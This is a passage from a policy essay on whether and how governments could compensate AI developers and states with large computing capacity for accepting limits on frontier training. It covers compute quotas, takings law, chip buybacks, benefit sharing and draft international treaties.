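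Nobody paid Anthropic for its six-week pause in pretraining. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage that calls six weeks very substantial, because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The rise suggests that investors did not mind the pause, but it is weak evidence about the pause's cost, because Amodei's essay also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

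Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but a six-week delay is far shorter than he would like. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an earlier essay, argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making models safer, and that a coordinated strategy would give them this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic has therefore accepted a short delay at its own expense, but wants its competitors bound before it accepts a long one.

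### Keeping customers while training slows

The most detailed proposals limit what developers do with their compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the government require each developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least another 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Raising the first minimum to 100 percent would amount to a pause, because developers would have to leave idle any chips they weren't using to serve customers.

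Auditors with access to the developers' internal systems would check how the developers used their chips. Developers would also promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Without those promises, a developer could sell compute to a friendly firm, have it do part of the training work and buy back the results. The group mentions subsidies only once, in a list of possible mechanisms.

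Its later version, in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), starts with regular disclosures that an independent auditor verifies. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it spends on capability research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

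The company in this example would have 2.7 times as much compute to sell, but its revenue would rise by less because extra supply lowers prices, particularly if every developer has to sell more at once. The company could already have sold that compute but used it for research, presumably because it expected research to earn more eventually. The right to keep selling therefore covers only part of its loss. It covers a larger part if the company valued research mainly as a way to stay ahead of competitors, since a rule that slows all of them removes much of the reason to do the research.

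Some companies would also lose less than others by accepting restrictions. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might move more compute from research to serving customers, and that cynics would say Meta is better at selling mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A company in that position gives up little by accepting restrictions. Leicht also warns that limits on inputs such as compute are fairly easy to game.

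### What Congress has offered

In June 2026 members of both parties published a draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would have required large developers to write risk plans and report serious incidents, and would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Axios' summary mentions no payment to developers.

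The draft did offer something the industry wanted, a three-year override of state laws on the development of AI models. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that this would have displaced a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, and that many companies wanted such relief to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Such relief works as a side payment if developers accept federal duties in return. It costs the federal budget nothing, but residents of states with stronger laws lose the protection of those laws.

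*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. But relief from state laws may be hard to deliver. The Washington Examiner quotes Chip Roy, a conservative House Republican, calling it a "non-starter". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei opposing both a broad override of state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Other developers may be more willing to accept restrictions in return for such relief.

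### A delay alone and a delay together

Developers ask for common rules more often than for money because a delay costs them less when their rivals must wait too. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 billion in profit today, and a delay moves that profit back by one year. At a 10 percent discount rate, $20 billion next year is worth $18.2 billion now, so the delay costs the developer about $1.8 billion if its rivals also wait and it loses no customers. If it waits alone, it will also lose some of its customers.

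| Share of customers lost during the delay | Profit, valued today ($ billion) | Cost of the delay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 10.9 |

A developer that would lose half its customers by waiting alone is $9.1 billion better off if the government makes its rivals wait too. Restricting the rivals therefore compensates the developer, because it keeps customers that those rivals would otherwise have won. Three identical developers would need about $5.5 billion in total to cover their losses from waiting together. That is half of what one of them would need to wait alone, and if the government paid only that one, the other two would keep training.

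The threat of legislation also affects the two cases differently. Suppose each developer sees a 60 percent chance that Congress will impose the one-year delay on everybody without compensation. Refusing a deal then costs it $1.1 billion on average. Its acceptance price for a deal that binds its rivals is $1.8 billion minus $1.1 billion, or $0.7 billion. Its acceptance price for a deal to stop alone is still $9.8 billion, because the law would harm it much less than stopping alone.

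Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the same contest in more detail. Three developers compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all their profits. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months. Gan attributes between 44 and 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for customers, depending on how dangerous full speed is, and the rest to each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. These percentages are averages over two ways of doing the calculation, and the model's inputs are assumptions, including a catastrophe risk of 25 or 75 percent at full speed.

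When just one developer in the model adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

Developers could try to agree on a delay among themselves. An earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have all of them stop related work whenever one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and Amodei's first essay says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Legal permission to coordinate could be worth billions to a developer and cost the Treasury nothing, but companies might also use it to keep prices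 high or shut out new competitors.

### When US law would require payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A regulation can count as a taking if it burdens property heavily enough. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains the two main tests. Under the total-loss rule, the government must pay if a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of the property. If some value remains, courts apply the test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. They ask how much value the owner lost, whether the owner had reasonable expectations when investing, and whether the measure resembles an outright seizure.

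A shared limit on training would probably not meet either test. The developer would keep its chips, models and customers, so the loss would not be total. In the worked example, a shared delay costs 9 percent of expected profit, and courts have refused compensation for much larger losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on brickmaking that, by the owner's account, cut the value of a site from $800,000 to $60,000. A developer whose chief executive has publicly called for speed limits would also struggle to show that it never expected one.

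A temporary limit is even easier to defend. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A current dispute may show how courts treat pauses on AI infrastructure. In May 2026 Hill County in Texas banned new data centres for a year, and a company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued for $100 million. National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026) reports that the company claims a total loss and, failing that, a taking under *Penn Central*. The company also argues that Texas counties have no power to impose such a ban. A win on that point would mean little for a law passed by Congress.

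Rules that make developers publish information are more exposed to takings claims. Publication ends a trade secret's legal protection, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. A pesticide maker had given data to the Environmental Protection Agency under a legal promise of secrecy, and the agency could not use that data to approve competitors' products without compensation. Musser notes that AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets because copyright and patents protect little of what goes into a model.

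Elon Musk's company xAI tested this argument in December 2025, when it sued to block California's training-data law as an uncompensated taking. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that the general disclosures it required threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. A court could rule differently on a law that required more detailed disclosures. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their formulas, although the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

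In the AI Futures Project's plan, the limit on training, which would cost developers the most, is fairly safe in court. The duty to publish safety research, including most of its code, is most likely to lead to a claim. Musser suggests two precautions that fit this duty well. The government should not promise secrecy it may later withdraw, and it should set up arbitration for claims, so that a court has less reason to strike down the whole law.

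| Measure | Would the government probably have to pay? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shared one-year limit on training | No | Chips and existing models keep earning |
| An order to publish valuable training methods | Quite possibly | Publication destroys a trade secret |
| An order to delete a finished model | Uncertain | The loss is total, but some judges apply the total-loss rule only to land |
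| Seizure of chips | Yes, except perhaps in an emergency | The government takes the property itself |

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50 percent of the stock of major AI producers, as a one-time tax, because AI was built on humanity's collective knowledge. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that this would plainly be a taking, whatever the government calls it. He also dislikes the stakes the Trump administration has acquired in companies such as Intel through regulatory pressure and subsidies, but considers them less obviously unconstitutional. Somin has political objections to the Sanders plan as well. His legal objection is strong where the government takes shares to gain control, but it would not rule out an ordinary tax on AI profits, which could finance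 any of the payments described below.

US law therefore gives developers a weak claim to payment for slowing down and a stronger one for giving up secrets or assets. In practice, governments can also restrict developers without paying them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and Nolan mentions no compensation.

### Four designs for paying developers

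The four designs below apply the methods of the earlier sections to AI. None comes from a published proposal, and the sums are invented except where a source is named.

#### Reimbursing added safety costs

The first design follows the Multilateral Fund. The government requires certain safety measures and pays the incremental cost of complying with them. The company bears any loss of profit.

Suppose a rule requires a developer to use $2 billion worth of compute a year for published safety research, and the developer was already using $500 million worth. Better security and access for auditors cost another $350 million. The incremental cost is $1.85 billion. Auditors can check invoices and logs of what each chip did, which is much easier than checking a forecast of profits.

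The hardest part is deciding what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and a company would have an incentive to bill the government for both. The project's solution is to require publication, so that a developer that used the subsidised compute to improve its models would have to share the improvement with its competitors. Publication also strengthens the argument for paying, because everyone benefits from published safety research and a single company therefore has too little incentive to fund it.

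Companies that acted early would lose out. A competitor that had spent nothing on safety research would receive $2.35 billion for reaching the same standard. Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026, would get nothing for doing so. A government could include early movers, as the Montreal Protocol's members did, by paying every developer a standard rate for each unit of published research.

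The price also depends on where the compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their current services, while taking it from research delays better ones. Which option hurts customers less depends on how much the finished technology would improve those services. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. If that is roughly right, reimbursing developers for lost sales could reduce the risk substantially without any payment for delayed models. But it would leave the risk at 51 percent, so it could not replace a limit on speed.

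#### Paying forgone profit

A government could pay a developer for the profit it loses by delaying a training run, using Germany's lignite contracts as a model. The delay would have a fixed length, and auditors would confirm that the developer had not started the run or moved it to another company's chips.

A delay may be harder to price than to verify. RWE's claim became credible once Germany based it on prices at which the company could already have sold its electricity. There are no such market prices for next year's revenue from an unfinished AI model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion and had made a profit in just two consecutive quarters. A company could use figures like these to support almost any compensation claim.

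The government could pay part of the sum later, as Germany does with LEAG. Once the delayed model is on sale, the government could use its actual earnings to estimate roughly what the lost year was worth. If the model earns $5 billion in its first year instead of the $20 billion the company forecast, the final payment would be smaller. The estimate would be less reliable than for a power plant, because a model released in 2028 faces different competitors and customers than it would have in 2027. Depending on how the contract measured earnings, the company could also inflate them by moving revenue from other products.

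A single developer also has a strong bargaining position. A government that wants the leader to stop has only one possible seller, so it cannot hold an auction, just as Germany could not for its large lignite plants. Paying for a delay that binds only the leader would also cost several times more than paying for a shared delay, for the reasons in the worked example.

#### Buying chips or companies

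A government could instead buy compute and take it out of use, as governments have done with fishing boats. Owners would offer chips in a reverse auction, and officials would rank the offers by price per unit of computing power. This design is the easiest of the four to verify, because inspectors could count the chips, match their serial numbers to the sale and watch the owner destroy them.

A chip buyback is probably also the easiest option to undo. Owners would first sell old chips that they were about to replace, just as fishermen sold their oldest boats. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate, if the government bought and destroyed a fifth of all chips, new chips would make up for the loss in less than two months. If it destroyed half, they would take six months. A buyback would achieve more if the government also limited sales of new chips, but most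 of the effect would then come from the limit.

Reducing compute also slows progress less than proportionally. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of its compute used for capability research takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get through the same stage. This is because doubling compute does not double research speed, and because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

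The payments would be enormous. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them covering future years. That is about 100 times what donors pledged to the Multilateral Fund from 1991 to 2025. A government might do better to buy out contracts for chips that manufacturers have not yet delivered, since it could pay a cancellation fee instead of the full price, but it would have to stop the manufacturer from selling the chips to someone else.

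Another weakness of buying an entire company and closing it is that competitors would hire its researchers, who would take most of what they know with them. Many sellers in New England's fishing buyout likewise kept fishing, and AI researchers are easier to re-employ than fishing boats. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The government could pay researchers to stay out of the field, but it could hardly pay everyone able to replace them.

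Purchases also create moral hazard, because investors who expect the government to pay $30,000 for a chip that will soon be worth $10,000 have a reason to order more. A cut-off date would remove this incentive for the first purchase, but investors could still order extra chips in anticipation of a second.

#### Allowances of compute or time

In the last design, the government spends nothing from its budget. It allows each developer a fixed amount of training compute per year, or lets it carry on as before until a set date. This follows Germany's 2000 agreement with its nuclear companies. The developer gives up unlimited training in exchange for a secure right to a limited amount. Auditors would check its use against the same disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose.

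Trading nuclear allowances did no harm, but trading allowances for training compute would be more dangerous. Suppose three developers each have an allowance of 100 units. If one buys the other two allowances, it can train a single model with 300 units instead of 100. Total compute has not changed, but the most capable model arrives sooner. A government would have to ban such trades or limit how much any developer can hold, and either rule would make the allowances less valuable as compensation.

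Saved allowances raise a similar problem. A developer that could save three years of training compute might use all of it in a few months. Allowances should therefore expire each year. They should also shrink over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute.

Allowances based on past use would reward developers for training more before the allowances were set. Using a baseline from before the first proposals would avoid this, but it would rely on unaudited figures. An equal allowance for each developer would avoid both problems but favour small companies, so the largest would resist it.

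An allowance can also create a new entitlement, as Germany's nuclear allowances did. A government that may need to tighten a training limit at short notice should avoid creating one. It could follow the US Clean Air Act, which states that the allowances it gives power plants to emit sulphur dioxide are not property rights. Developers would accept less secure allowances only if they had little choice.

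### The case for paying nothing

A government with the power to legislate may not need to pay developers. It probably owes them nothing for a shared limit on training, which would do them little harm compared with stopping alone. Hicks thought compensation was harder to justify for people who should have allowed for the risk of a reform, and developers had plenty of warning, since the heads of these companies were publicly describing that risk in 2026. Anyone who invested in frontier training after the July letter has a particularly weak claim to compensation.

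A shared delay might even make the companies better off. In the worked example, suppose a catastrophe would wipe out the $20 billion, and that a shared year of safety work lowers its probability from 20 to 10 percent. The expected profit is $16 billion without the delay and $18 billion a year later with it, which is worth about $16.4 billion today, so the developers should agree to the delay without payment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related result for two companies that watch each other's progress. If the danger of getting ahead of safety research is high enough, neither company gains by racing when the other holds back, so they can keep to a safe pace without a government.

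That argument depends on the companies believing in the danger. If a developer thinks the delay would lower the risk only from 2 to 1 percent, its expected profit falls from $19.6 billion to $18 billion, so it would want $1.6 billion to agree. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that low risk leads both companies to race, and that at intermediate levels either racing or restraint is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. A government might therefore get more for its money by paying for auditors and monitoring than for the delay itself.

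The best argument for paying developers more than the law requires is that it could bring a limit into force sooner. Developers with a great deal of money at stake can lobby against a bill before it passes, and a court can then take years to decide whether the law is valid. If the most dangerous period is only a year or two away, it could be worth paying a few billion dollars to bring a binding limit forward by six months. The payment should go to every developer that accepts the limit, and it should be close to the cost of a delay they all share. If a government instead covered the loss from stopping alone, it would pay billions to make up for customers who had moved to a competitor.

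A common limit also harms people outside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics fear intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. If a training limit keeps newcomers out, established developers can charge more for their existing models, and some might gain from the limit even without payment. Customers would then pay higher prices for older models, and the developers would receive a cash payment as well. A government could offset this by taxing the extra profit or by reserving part of the permitted training compute for newcomers.

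Other groups that lose from a limit on training have a fairer claim to compensation than the developers, though less power to block a deal. A limit means fewer orders for chip makers and less work for data-centre builders and the towns that expected it. Germany's coal regions and unions had seats in the negotiations over the country's exit from coal, but the talks on pacing have so far been mostly between the government and the largest companies. Of those companies' suppliers, only Nvidia signed the White House Accord.

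## What paying states with large computing capacity could look like

A limit on training in the United States would not stop developers in other countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A longer pause needs the consent of many more states, and some of them will want something in return.

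### Who would have to agree

The United States and China hold most of the world's compute. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. These shares are only a rough guide, because the count covered perhaps a fifth or less of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since.

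The United States and China would each give up a lead in AI, or the chance of one. As with competing developers, how much each loses depends mostly on whether its rival waits too.

States that host large data centres without leading in AI would mainly lose revenue. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers of AI chips that might resent new conditions. If a limit covers only training, their data centres can still run existing models for customers. Suppose developers would have paid a host $2 billion a year to train models there, and other customers will pay $1.5 billion a year to use the same chips. The host loses $500 million a year, plus the cost of letting inspectors in.

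Most other states have no frontier programme and would give up only the option of starting one. Suppose a government expects $10 billion from a future programme and $5 billion from running existing models on imported chips. It estimates a 70 percent chance that members of an agreement would cut off its chip supply if it refused to join, in which case it would lose both. Staying out is worth 30 percent of $15 billion, or $4.5 billion. Joining is worth $5 billion, because the government could keep running existing models, so it gains by joining even without a payment. If it puts the chance of a cut-off at 50 percent, staying out is worth $7.5 billion and its acceptance price is $2.5 billion.

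That threat depends on the few places that make the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Taiwan and the Netherlands have little frontier AI of their own, but either could demand a lot in return for cooperating. They would also lose sales if the agreement limited production.

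### What other states could receive

Benefit sharing here means giving other states access to AI services, chips or revenue in return for accepting limits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any effort to spread AI's gains between countries. Many people support benefit sharing to reduce poverty or dependence on foreign technology, rather than to win agreement to limits. Side payments go to states that could block or undermine a deal, including some rich ones, whereas aid should go to the countries that need it most.

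Some proposals are meant to serve both aims. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines sharing economic gains and technology with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an explicit bargain in which a US-led coalition would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits among its members and keep dangerous systems from spreading. The benefits would help compensate members for the burden of regulation. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

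| Offer | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The recipient can spend it on anything | Donors may stop paying |
| Access to AI services | The giver keeps the chips and the model | The giver can cut it off |
| Chips | The recipient can run its own services | The recipient can also train models |
| A share of AI revenue | It grows as the industry grows | The recipient gains from looser limits |
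| A security guarantee | It addresses the fear of a rival's AI | Nobody can enforce it in a crisis |
| The rival's equal restraint | It needs no budget | Each side must be able to check the other |

An offer of AI services is worth little if the recipient can already buy them. Dennis and colleagues note that the best-known chatbots are available in most countries, and that markets may spread many of AI's benefits on their own. The offer therefore has to include something the recipient cannot easily buy, such as access to an unreleased model or guaranteed service when chips are scarce.

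A share of revenue is easier to promise than a fixed sum, because nobody has to forecast the industry's profits. According to Belfield, a French government commission proposed a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. A 1 percent share of $500 billion in yearly revenue would raise $5 billion. But if members later had to tighten a limit and revenue fell by half, the recipients would lose $2.5 billion a year, so they would have a reason to vote against the tighter limit.

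Security guarantees have a poor recent record. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia signed assurances in 1994 that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government that expects AI to decide future wars will remember this if a rival offers it protection in exchange for giving up its own AI programme.

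#### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Every benefit in the table except the rival's restraint can leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. A government can give away medicines, cheap AI services or a billion dollars and still decide alone which models its companies train. It shares power if it gives another state a vote on those decisions, a copy of its best model or enough chips to build a rival one. The distinction isn't sharp, because a large enough payment also makes the recipient more powerful.

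A state with little to lose may settle for benefits, but one that abandons a serious programme will probably want some power, such as a vote. Its bargaining position weakens each year as its researchers and factories fall behind, and the payer needs its consent less. This is Acemoglu's commitment problem applied to countries. A vote is harder to withdraw than a subsidy, but it offers little protection if the payer becomes strong enough to ignore it. The recipient's best protection is therefore for the payer to accept restrictions too.

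### Why chips are a risky gift

Chips are probably the most attractive payment the United States and its allies could offer, but most chips that can run an AI model can also help train one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. By their figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach that limit. A thousand would take less than 12 days, and 100,000 would take less than three hours. A country that accepted 1,000 chips for its hospitals and schools could therefore use them to break the ban within two weeks.

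Supervised access is meant to give the benefit without this danger. The simplest method is to keep the chips in the provider's country and let the recipient use them over the internet. If the recipient insists on having the chips on its own soil, it can house them in a building that foreign inspectors monitor.

Engineers can also limit the chips themselves. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slowing the connections between chips hinders training while still letting them run finished models. Belfield suggests that exporters could sell chips with such limits to countries that would not qualify for ordinary ones. Chips could also slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a coded approval signal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a determined government are two to five years away. Until then, they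 would rely on inspectors at the data centre or have the owner switch the chips off.

Supervised access is safer for the supplier but worth less to the recipient, because the supplier can end it. Suppose access is worth $1 billion a year for ten years. If the recipient sees a one in five chance each year that the supplier will end it permanently, it can expect about $3.6 billion instead of $10 billion, even before discounting. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use the recipient's dependence to force unrelated concessions. A recipient that fears this will ask for chips it controls, which the supplier wanted to avoid providing. Requiring several governments to approve any cut-off would help, but it would make a real violation harder to punish.

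### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent in security policy is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and members able to help them develop it promised to do so. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

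In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably contributed to this, but the civilian nuclear help it promised members cannot explain most of the restraint. Many members had the protection of a nuclear ally, and many others had never wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member.

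Civilian nuclear assistance also helped some weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving such assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Some may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, but a supplier who cannot tell which ones still risks aiding a weapons programme.

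Later exceptions weakened the bargain. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual requirement of full inspections, although it had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemption may have been good diplomacy, but it gave a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty much of what members had received for giving up nuclear weapons.

The United States also tried a direct side payment. In 1994 it promised North Korea two power reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready, if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The payment secured a freeze of about eight years at the plants that inspectors could see. The deal broke down after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The reactors were never finished, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested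 a weapon in 2006.

Chips would give suppliers more continuing influence than reactors did. A reactor can run for decades, but Belfield points out that AI chips soon become outdated, which makes them hard to stockpile. A supplier can treat each new generation as an instalment and withhold it from a country that breaks the rules, much as the Multilateral Fund withholds money from one that misses a target.

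### What three proposals offer states

#### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban the largest training runs and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Members would have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities.

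Owners could keep their chips. According to another version of the notes, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

No article in the draft provides for paying states to join. The incentive is that members may keep, buy and make AI chips under supervision, while they would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to non-members. The only contributions the draft requires from states are from the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which would finance the budget. Compensation appears only in the commentary, and only for chip owners. Governments could pay for chips they took, buy chips from willing sellers or subsidise electricity at monitored sites.

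The draft also offers no compensation to a state that later leaves. That state would have to give a year's notice and then surrender its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. This discourages withdrawal, but it also makes joining riskier. A government that has spent $10 billion on data centres would risk all of it under rules that two other governments can change.

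#### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes building on the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, mainly against China. Countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that met the safety standards of a new international agency, modelled on the IAEA. A state that failed to meet them could qualify again by correcting the problem. The agreement would need few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain.

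This proposal does not provide for paying states either, but the new agency would have a second duty to spread the benefits of AI, such as by helping countries acquire skills and computing infrastructure. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency at first, so the proposal is mainly a way to win over hosts and smaller states. These benefits cannot induce China to restrain itself, and cutting China off gives it a stronger reason to make its own chips.

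#### Plan A

"AI 2040: Plan A", the AI Futures Project's proposal for how governments should handle powerful AI, would have the United States and China make nearly all use of compute visible to each other. Each could also destroy the other's compute, but would lose its own by doing so. "AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?", a critique posted online, identifies the fear of falling behind as China's main reason to sign and mentions no payment to either country.

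The critic mainly objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic argues that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle such a dispute, and that any procedure acceptable to one side would probably be unacceptable to the other.

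One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how many rules to include and would welcome a better structure. The author also argued that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the point about getting governments to sign. A government would give up control of its compute at the start without knowing what it might have to concede later, and would want more in return for that risk.

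The critic also doubts that the threat of destruction would work as it does with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether a training method is dangerous. If one country's economy relied less on AI than the other's, its government might even gain by destroying both countries' compute.

The monitoring would also affect people who have no part in the negotiations. According to the critic, the plan guarantees that users' requests will go unrecorded on only 100,000 H100s' worth of compute worldwide. The author replied that the plan could still work if requests went unrecorded on a much larger share of compute.

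| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | United States and China | United States and allied chip makers | United States and China |
| Main reason to join | Keeping and buying chips | Importing the newest chips | Not falling behind, and equal restraint |
| Payment to states | None | None, but an agency would share benefits | None mentioned in the critique |
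| How members settle disputes | Council decides by consensus | The agency's findings on compliance guide exporters | Governments bargain case by case |

Under MIRI's draft, a member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then order an inspection or call for sanctions. This procedure would work for smaller members, but the Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block any decision against itself. A dispute between those two countries would still end in bargaining, backed by the draft's permission to sabotage or attack a dangerous project as a last resort.

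### Whether a coalition could buy out the outsiders

Some states may refuse to join any agreement. Bård Harstad's *Buy Coal!* (2012) suggests a way to deal with them in climate policy. If a coalition of countries closes its own coal mines, the world price rises and outsiders dig more. If it burns less coal instead, the price falls and outsiders burn more. Harstad showed that the coalition can avoid both kinds of leakage by buying foreign deposits and leaving them in the ground.

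Suppose coal sells for $50 a tonne, and a country outside the coalition has two unused deposits that would cost $55 and $58 a tonne to mine. If the coalition closes enough of its own mines to raise the price to $60, the outsider will open both. It would earn a profit of only $5 and $2 a tonne, so the coalition can buy the deposits cheaply beforehand. The outsider then has nothing left to open at $60, so its output does not rise. The coalition can therefore limit supply without limiting its own demand, and everyone pays the same price for coal. In Harstad's model, the outcome is efficient even though some countries never join.

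The model works only if sellers honour the sale and buyers pay. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of a national park untouched if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and it decided to drill.

Harstad's result applies poorly to chips because a country that sells its chips, unlike one that sells a coal deposit, can use the money to buy new ones. The coalition would therefore have to control production, either by limiting it or by buying everything the leading factories make. Scher and colleagues would allow yearly production limits. Belfield suggests a joint AI project by the United States and its allies that might eventually buy all the most advanced chips. Both methods work only until outsiders can manufacture enough of their own, and China already makes some AI chips. Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate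 that between 100,000 and one million H100s have been smuggled into China.

Chips also differ from coal deposits in price. The deposits that cause leakage are cheap to buy because they are barely profitable, but the most important chips belong to governments and companies determined to train powerful models. Those owners would demand the highest prices, so a general offer would mostly attract old chips, as with a domestic buyback.

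Old chips can also become more dangerous as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of AI to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years. Buying out stocks of chips would therefore have little lasting effect unless the coalition also slowed research. It might still be useful in the first months of an agreement, to remove a large cluster from a country willing to sell but not to join.

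### Who could pay the United States or China

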